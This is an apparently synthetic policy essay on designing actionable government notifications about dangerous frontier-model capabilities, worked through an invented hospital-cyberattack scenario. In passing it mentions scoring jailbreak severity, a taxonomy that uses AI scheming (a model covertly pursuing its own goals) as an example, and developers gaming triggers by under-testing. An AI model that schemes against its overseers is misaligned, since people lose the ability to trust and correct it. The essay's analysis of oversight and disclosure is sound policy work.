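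A company needs to protect some information even from people it works with, and outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. Their colleagues may not know either. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The communications could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because employees who are unsure what the rules allow will probably say much less than they are permitted to.

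The following month, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. A news story based on employees' fears can alert officials but gives them little to act on. They would need information they could check, including test results and the name of someone to question.

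California's SB 53 protects some of these employees from retaliation by the developer. To qualify, they must be responsible for managing critical safety risks, reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, and report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR, so it may not protect an employee who tells one of them first.

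### What to keep secret

The White House's unpublished August framework for reviewing models has become the main example in the dispute over secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, says the administration's reason is unclear, but it may have been protecting national security or avoiding comment from outside experts.

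Some details should stay secret. A description of an unpatched flaw can help an attacker as much as the engineer fixing it, and a working jailbreak is useful mainly to people who want to misuse the model. If the government published its test questions, developers could train a model to do well or badly on them.

These reasons do not apply to most parts of a procedure. An attacker gains very little from knowing which office receives a developer's notice, how long it has to respond, or who will call the hospitals. Hospitals could use that information to prepare, and smaller developers could find out whether the rules cover them. The government could publish these parts of the framework and keep the tests classified.

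Defenders can also manage without some of the dangerous details, as the experiment with letters to website operators suggested. The software's maker has to write the patch, so it needs much more detail than a hospital does.

### Remedies and their costs

*Independent confirmation* would help officials decide how far to believe a developer that says its model is dangerous, or one that says a jailbreak is harmless. In June an outside tester could have tried Amazon's requests on a few weaker models, probably within a day or two, before officials decided how long the ban should last. Testing mainly takes time and skilled staff. Both sides also have to trust the tester, so it would be better to choose testers before a dispute starts. Axios reports that Anthropic had enlisted one security expert whom officials dismissed as a "radical Democrat".

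Testers also need an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. The measures are sensible, but the companies writing them benefit from low scores, so someone else should do the scoring.

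*Protection for good-faith reports* reduces the penalties companies face for being honest. In November, the Super Intelligence Force recommended that agencies limit penalties for companies that report incidents, but the recommendation does not bind regulators. A careless company could abuse stronger protection by reporting a problem to escape punishment for causing it. The law could reduce this risk by barring regulators from penalising a company on the basis of its report, while letting them punish negligence they prove in other ways. It should not protect companies that deliberately conceal problems.

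*Separating the office that receives warnings from the one that imposes penalties* has worked in aviation. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. OpenAI has proposed that CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, should oversee frontier AI safety instead of the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). That alone would not separate the two roles, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter.

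A separate office would still have to pass on some warnings immediately, for instance if someone had stolen a model's weights. Congress could list these exceptions in advance so that developers know what will stay confidential. Without such a list, the office might withhold an urgent warning to keep companies' trust, which would harm hospitals.

*Tiered disclosure* gives each group only the details it needs. Testers might get access to the model, while the maker of the affected software gets the faulty code, hospitals get the protective steps, and the public gets a summary. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, as Anthropic found when unauthorised users reached Mythos through a supplier. Whoever assigns the tiers also gains power over companies, because early access to a strong model is valuable. The government could limit favouritism by publishing the criteria for each tier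 and letting excluded companies, such as a small hospital supplier, appeal.

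## How to design a notification that leads to action

A developer that is willing to warn the government has to decide what to write, and officials have to decide what they will do when the warning arrives. Researchers have published four proposals relevant to these decisions. They mostly cover what developers should report and to whom, and only one would have the recipients commit to a response.

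### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The most detailed proposal, from June 2024, is for *coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities*. A dual-use capability, such as finding software flaws, can be used for both defense and attack. Coordinated disclosure comes from cybersecurity, where people who discover a flaw usually tell those who can fix it before they tell the public.

The proposal has three roles. *Finders* discover what a model can do. They may be the developer's own testers, outside evaluators, independent researchers or government scientists. A *coordinator*, ideally a government office, receives their reports and passes on the important ones. *Defenders* are the agencies and companies that can reduce the harm. For the hospital finding, the process would go roughly like this:

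1. The developer's testers discover, partway through training, that the model can break into the records software.
2. The developer reports this to the coordinator on a standard form, which covers the tests, the safeguards and the computing power used. It leaves out trade secrets such as the model's architecture and training data.
3. The coordinator judges how urgent the report is and sends it to a working group for that type of risk. CISA would lead the group for cyberattacks and the health department the one for biological weapons. The coordinator itself would deal with dangers that no agency covers, such as a model acting on its own.
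4. CISA repeats the test and, if the result is alarming, tells the National Security Council. Meanwhile the developer tightens its security and restricts the model.
5. Agencies and the developer use the model to look for flaws in critical infrastructure, so that the owners can patch them.

The proposal's cyber example ends a year later, when a hostile country builds a similar model and finds little left to attack. This is optimistic, because most of the difficulty is in the fifth step, which the example assumes will work. The proposal suggests deadlines for developers' reports but not for defenders, and it does not explain what happens if a working group meets and does nothing. The suggested form also omits the planned release date and a list of who is exposed. CISA would have to find out both before it could ask any hospital to act.

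Parts of this system, such as the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, existed by December 2026. But the White House's June order gives no office the job of turning a developer's finding into requests to particular hospitals.

### Earlier reports and promised responses

Developers often share what they know about a model's dangers only when they release it, which is too late for many precautions. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, suggest breaking each dangerous capability down into the simpler skills it depends on. They arrange these *precursory capabilities* in zones that lead up to a "red line", a level of risk unacceptable without adequate safeguards. A developer would report each skill to a government AI safety institute as soon as tests revealed it. The institute would apply stricter secrecy as the skills got closer to the red line, and would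 alert its counterparts abroad.

For the hospital software, the zones might run from explaining a known flaw, to finding a new one, to writing code that exploits it, to breaking in without help. Officials would hear about the danger sooner, but with less certainty that it would arrive. This approach works less well if a new model acquires several of these skills at once. Pistillo and Stix illustrate it with *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, so someone would still have to work out the zones for hacking. They focus on whom to notify and when, and leave the response to the recipients.

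*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell only governments how they trained a model, but share information about its dangerous capabilities and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. A company would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. Government recipients would need to keep secrets, understand the reports, act independently, and have the resources and legal authority to respond. Without that authority, an office could not use what it learned to help a hospital. The paper leaves open whether a report should be due a set number of days before release or when a model reaches a certain capability.

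*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public register of planned responses to a set of imagined crises. Developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm, and companies and agencies do not know what the others would do if prevention failed. In the register, AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The register's staff would look for gaps, for instance if CISA and the health department were each relying on the other to phone the hospitals. Organisations might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own threshold was met.

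The case for the register rests on argument and on analogies with nuclear safety, epidemics and infrastructure. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure how large the fund had to be. This is suggestive, but a federal agency is very different from a player in a laboratory game.

| Proposal | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
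|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Who reports, who coordinates and which agency leads on each risk | Release date, who is exposed, deadlines for defenders, proof that they acted |
| Zoning taxonomy (Pistillo and Stix) | When to report early signs, to whom and with how much secrecy | What recipients should do |
| Responsible reporting (Kolt and colleagues) | What to report and who may see it | When to report, what recipients should do |
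| Response register (Mengesha) | Thresholds, actions and resources, filed in advance | What a notice about a particular model should contain |

The proposals are compatible. A developer could use the zones to decide when to report, and the coordinator could send the developer's report to agencies that had already filed their responses. The agencies would still need a message that connects the finding to those responses.

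### The parts of an action notice

The table lists seven parts that a notification needs if it is to lead to action, and the support for each. "Trials" are experiments that compared groups of people or organisations, "cases" are past warnings and disasters, and "reasoning" means argument alone.

| Part | What it states | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confidence | What the model did, how often, and what nobody has tested | Trials: volunteers made better decisions when they knew the probability of harm |
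| Who is exposed | The product, version and settings at risk | Trials: owners told of a flaw in their own site or server repaired more |
| Planned release date | When outsiders get the model, and when internal use began | Reasoning |
| Requested steps | One action each, with an action owner, a backup and a deadline | Trials for giving full details; cases for owners and deadlines; reasoning for backups |
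| What the developer will provide or delay | Access, engineers, the faulty code, and conditions for holding the release | Cases for early access, such as Project Glasswing; reasoning for the conditions |
| Readback | The recipient's own account of the danger and of each step | Cases, especially Pearl Harbor; trials for sending one reminder |
| Update or withdrawal | The date on which the sender will confirm, change or cancel the notice | Cases, such as Japan's tsunami warnings in 2011 |

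The trials involved website owners, network operators and laboratory volunteers. Nobody has tested a complete notice of this kind on a government, so the case for combining the parts is based on reasoning, even where there is better evidence for the individual parts.

The steps are the hardest part to write. Each step needs an owner with the power to complete it, so "CISA secures the hospitals" is not a usable step, because CISA cannot order a hospital to disconnect anything. CISA can be responsible for calling the hospital, and the hospital's head of IT can be responsible for any disconnection. Developers seldom know who these people are, so the agencies have to write the list of steps beforehand, with names and backups, and the developer adds the product and the dates.

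Pistillo and Stix describe *tearlines*, a practice in which intelligence agencies write part of a secret report so that they can pass it on without revealing sources or methods. A developer could tier the details of a notice by writing the hospitals' part in the same way.

A withdrawal date matters because precautions also cause problems. A hospital that blocked its server in April because of a mistaken finding could still be struggling with remote access in October if nobody told it the warning no longer applied.

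### Graded levels

A notice should also carry a level, so that officials have options between doing everything and doing nothing. CISA sorts software flaws into categories such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act", and the proposal for coordinated disclosure recommends a similar scale for AI capabilities. The proposal notes that words alone can mislead, since one official might take "high" to mean ten deaths and another a thousand. Defining each level by the evidence that triggers it and the steps that follow is safer.

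The table applies the rule for acting (cost divided by loss avoided) to the invented hospital figures, in which an attack on unprotected hospitals would cost $1 billion. The losses avoided at levels 3 and 4 account for the steps hospitals have already taken.

| Level | Evidence | Chance of a major attack | Example of a step | Cost and loss avoided | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | The model shows an early skill, such as finding new flaws in practice software | 5% | Count exposed servers and check the hospitals' phone numbers | $200,000 to avoid $20 million | 1% |
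| 2. Prepare | The developer's tests show that the model can break in | 17% | Block the server's internet connections and practise working from paper | $20 million to avoid $400 million | 5% |
| 3. Protect | Independent testers get the same result | 46% | Postpone non-urgent appointments to install an emergency patch | $60 million to avoid $300 million | 20% |
| 4. Emergency | An attacker has used the model to break into a hospital | Close to 100% | Disconnect every records server and run the wards from paper | $120 million to avoid $200 million | 60% |

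Weak evidence is enough to justify inexpensive steps. At level 1, blocking the servers would only break even, so hospitals can reasonably wait. At level 2, they should block the servers but not yet postpone appointments. The level also has to come down when the evidence weakens. If the independent testers found nothing, the chance of an attack would fall from 17% back to 5%, and the developer could withdraw the notice.

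The levels are based on reasoning, although the flood scheme in Bangladesh also worked in two stages. Real officials would have much rougher estimates than these, but they could still agree on the order of the steps and on what evidence would trigger each one.

### One finding, two notices

The hospital example shows how much the form of a notice matters. This version only informs:

> Our next model, due for release in May, has significantly stronger cyber capabilities than its predecessor. It succeeds on 75% of our exploit-development tasks, up from 31%. We believe it could increase the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, including hospitals. We have strengthened our safeguards and would be glad to brief you.

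Even if all of this is true and CISA's director takes it very seriously, the most likely result is a meeting, because the notification offers only a briefing.

In the second version, the developer asks for action. The agencies wrote the list of steps a year earlier, for any model that can break into hospital software.

> To CISA's duty officer, with copies to the software's maker, the health department and the NSA. 12 April. Level 2.
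>
> *Finding.* Our unreleased model broke into a test server running version 6 of the hospital records software on 15 of 20 attempts. The person using it had little training. We are confident of this result, but we do not know how the model would do against a hospital that is watching for intruders. We have not tested other versions.
>
> *Who is exposed.* Any hospital whose version 6 server accepts internet connections is exposed. We do not know how many there are.
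>
> *Release.* We plan to release the model on 12 May. Our staff began using it on 2 April.
>
> *Steps requested.*
>
> 1. By 14 April, CISA's scanning team lists the exposed servers. Backup: the software's maker.
> 2. By 19 April, the health department's emergency desk phones every hospital on the list and asks it to block the server's internet connections. Backup: CISA's regional offices.
> 3. By 25 April, the government's testing center repeats our test. Backup: the NSA.
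> 4. By 30 April, the maker's head of security releases a patch. Backup: the maker's chief engineer, with help from our staff.
> 5. By 9 May, each hospital's head of IT installs the patch. Backup: the maker's support team.
>
> *What we will do.* We have given the maker the faulty code, and its engineers can use the model from tomorrow. If more than 10% of the exposed servers are still unprotected on 9 May, we will delay the release by 14 days.
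>
> *Reply.* We ask you to phone us within four hours and tell us in your own words what the danger is and which steps you accept, change or refuse. After that, we ask for progress figures every week.
>
> *Next notice.* On 26 April we will confirm, change or withdraw this notice.

It makes sense for the testing center to be responsible for the third step because, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes, assessments under the executive order may build on the center's existing evaluations.

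### The first 30 days

CISA's duty officer calls back after three hours and accepts all the steps. The officer adds that CISA will advise hospitals to upgrade to version 6, which would make things worse, because version 6 is the one the model can break into. The developer's engineer corrects the mistake before anyone acts on it.

CISA's scanning team finds 160 exposed servers and delivers the list on 14 April. The first hospital blocks its server the next day, while the government's testers are still setting up. In the earlier 30-day example, officials used 20 days before any repairs began. Here the first protective step comes after three days, because the agencies agreed in advance that a developer's own result is enough to start the easy protective steps.

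The health department misses its deadline. By the evening of 19 April, its two available staff have reached only 70 of the 160 hospitals, because many of the phone numbers are out of date. Under the plan, an unfinished step passes to its backup at nine the next morning, without a meeting or a request for help. CISA's regional offices divide up the other 90 hospitals and get working numbers from the software's maker, whose support team talks to the hospitals regularly. They finish on 23 April, four days late. If they had failed too, the step would have passed to the national cyber director, who can put pressure on both agencies.

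Meanwhile the health department phones its 70 hospitals again to check what they have done. One has reminded its staff not to open suspicious emails but has left the server open to the internet, so the caller explains the request again and stays on the line until an engineer has blocked the connection.

On 25 April the testing center reports that the model got in on 13 of 20 attempts. This is close enough to the developer's result to raise the notice to level 3. In its update the next day, the developer tells hospitals to set aside a day for the patch, and the health department releases money for overtime. The maker publishes the patch on 30 April, as planned.

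CISA scans again on 9 May. Of the 160 servers, 121 have the patch and another 27 are still vulnerable but no longer accept internet connections. The remaining 12, or 7.5%, are unprotected. That is below the 10% that would have delayed the release, so the model comes out on 12 May. CISA's regional staff have spoken to the chief executives of all 12 hospitals but cannot force them to act.

Those 12 hospitals are in danger. A stricter condition might have protected them for another two weeks, but a rival could have released a similar model in the meantime. The right cut-off depends on how quickly the last hospitals are likely to act, and somebody has to choose it before the notice goes out.

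### Measuring preparedness

After 30 days officials could truthfully report that CISA's director had read the notice within an hour, that three agencies had met twice a week, and that all 160 hospitals had taken a call. These figures measure awareness. They would be exactly the same if no hospital had touched its server. Four other measures come closer to preparedness:

| Measure | How to count it | Result in the example |
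|---|---|---|
| Share of steps completed | Steps finished by their deadlines, then by the release | 3 of 5 on time; 4 of 5 by the release |
| Time to first action | Days from the notice to the first change that makes an attack harder | 3 days |
| Share of exposed systems repaired | Scan the systems instead of asking their owners | 76% patched, 17% only blocked, 7.5% unprotected |
| Performance in unannounced exercises | Give staff the problem without warning and see whether they can cope | 7 of 10 wards worked from paper for four hours |

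Each of these measures can mislead if officials use it alone. The share of steps completed counts listing servers the same as installing a patch. The time to first action may reflect one unusually careful hospital, so it helps to also record how long it took for half of the hospitals to act. Scans are better than self-reports, but they cannot detect everything inside a hospital's network, and their results may be out of date within a week if an engineer reconnects a blocked server.

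Unannounced exercises are probably the most informative measure because they test people, equipment and plans together. In the example, CISA phones ten hospitals on 5 May and asks one ward in each to stop using electronic records for the afternoon. The three wards that fail have run out of printed medication charts, which no scan would have revealed. An exercise must not put patients at risk, so it has to be small and staff must be able to stop it at any time. Mengesha proposes regular tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a crisis. These are cheaper and good at exposing disagreements about who does what, but they don't test whether supplies such as printed charts are actually there.

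The choice of measures rests mostly on reasoning, although the Hurricane Pam exercise did reveal serious gaps before a disaster. The government could publish the totals so the public can judge its response. It should keep the names of unprotected hospitals secret, since attackers would find them useful.

### Objections

*Developers should not set the government's tasks.* A private company has no democratic authority, and its priorities may differ from the public's. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argue that governments should set the objectives for their measurement of AI and keep control of the core infrastructure. Otherwise, they predict, companies will fund measurement that suits "narrow commercial interests". Clark worked at Anthropic, so the argument came partly from inside the industry.

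Their argument concerns measurement, but it applies at least as strongly to emergency tasks. This is why, in the design above, the agencies write the list of steps and can change or refuse any of them if they give a reason. A developer might still request steps that benefit itself, such as having every hospital scan its software with the developer's own model. The rules could forbid developers from using a notice to ask anyone to buy from them, but allow them to offer free access during the emergency.

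*Small agencies will be swamped.* The proposal for coordinated disclosure estimated that a coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. At the top of that range, each staff member would handle about 67 reports, more than one a week. That seems manageable for sorting reports but not for following each one until the last hospital has acted. The estimate also dates from 2024, when far fewer models could find serious flaws.

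Levels help because most reports should stay at level 1, where they create only a few hours' work. Careful targeting also helps, as in the example, where CISA's list let officials phone 160 hospitals instead of every hospital in the country. But a rural hospital with one IT technician may be unable to install an emergency patch however good the notice is. The executive order promises such hospitals help "subject to the availability of appropriations". If Congress does not provide the money, this objection is largely correct.

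*Checklists replace judgement.* Officials may complete the listed steps and overlook a danger not on the list. Mengesha acknowledges a similar problem with the response register, since organisations might treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation, or file plans they have no intention or ability to carry out. The notice leaves room for judgement in the choice of level, the right to refuse a step and the requirement to describe the danger in one's own words. That last requirement exposed the duty officer's mistake about version 6, which a box marked "received and understood" would not have revealed. Unannounced exercises can expose plans that exist only on paper. However, a list written for hospital software will be little use if the next model is dangerous in a way nobody expected, and officials will then have to improvise.

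*Developers and agencies can both game a trigger.* A developer that wants to avoid level 2 could test its model less thoroughly. An agency could mark a step as complete after only leaving a voicemail. Officials who dislike a release could also use the 14-day delay to hold it up by working slowly.

Part of the answer is to separate the people who write a trigger from those who decide whether a model has met it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the executive order lets the NSA director do both, with no outside expert to catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, because these centers do not depend on developers' money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would take time, and a 30-day notice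 leaves little, so in the design above the cheap steps begin before any outsider has confirmed the finding.

Publishing the levels, but not the test questions, would also make gaming easier to spot. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that, as of October 2026, it was unclear even which models the unpublished August framework covered.

Financial penalties may deter companies. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers pay a bond in advance and get it back gradually as long as they report in good faith. A bond would motivate an agency less, because officials who missed a deadline would lose public money, not their own. For agencies, an automatic handover to a backup and a published record of missed deadlines seem more promising. The single 14-day limit on the delay would also keep officials from blocking a release indefinitely by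 failing to finish their work.
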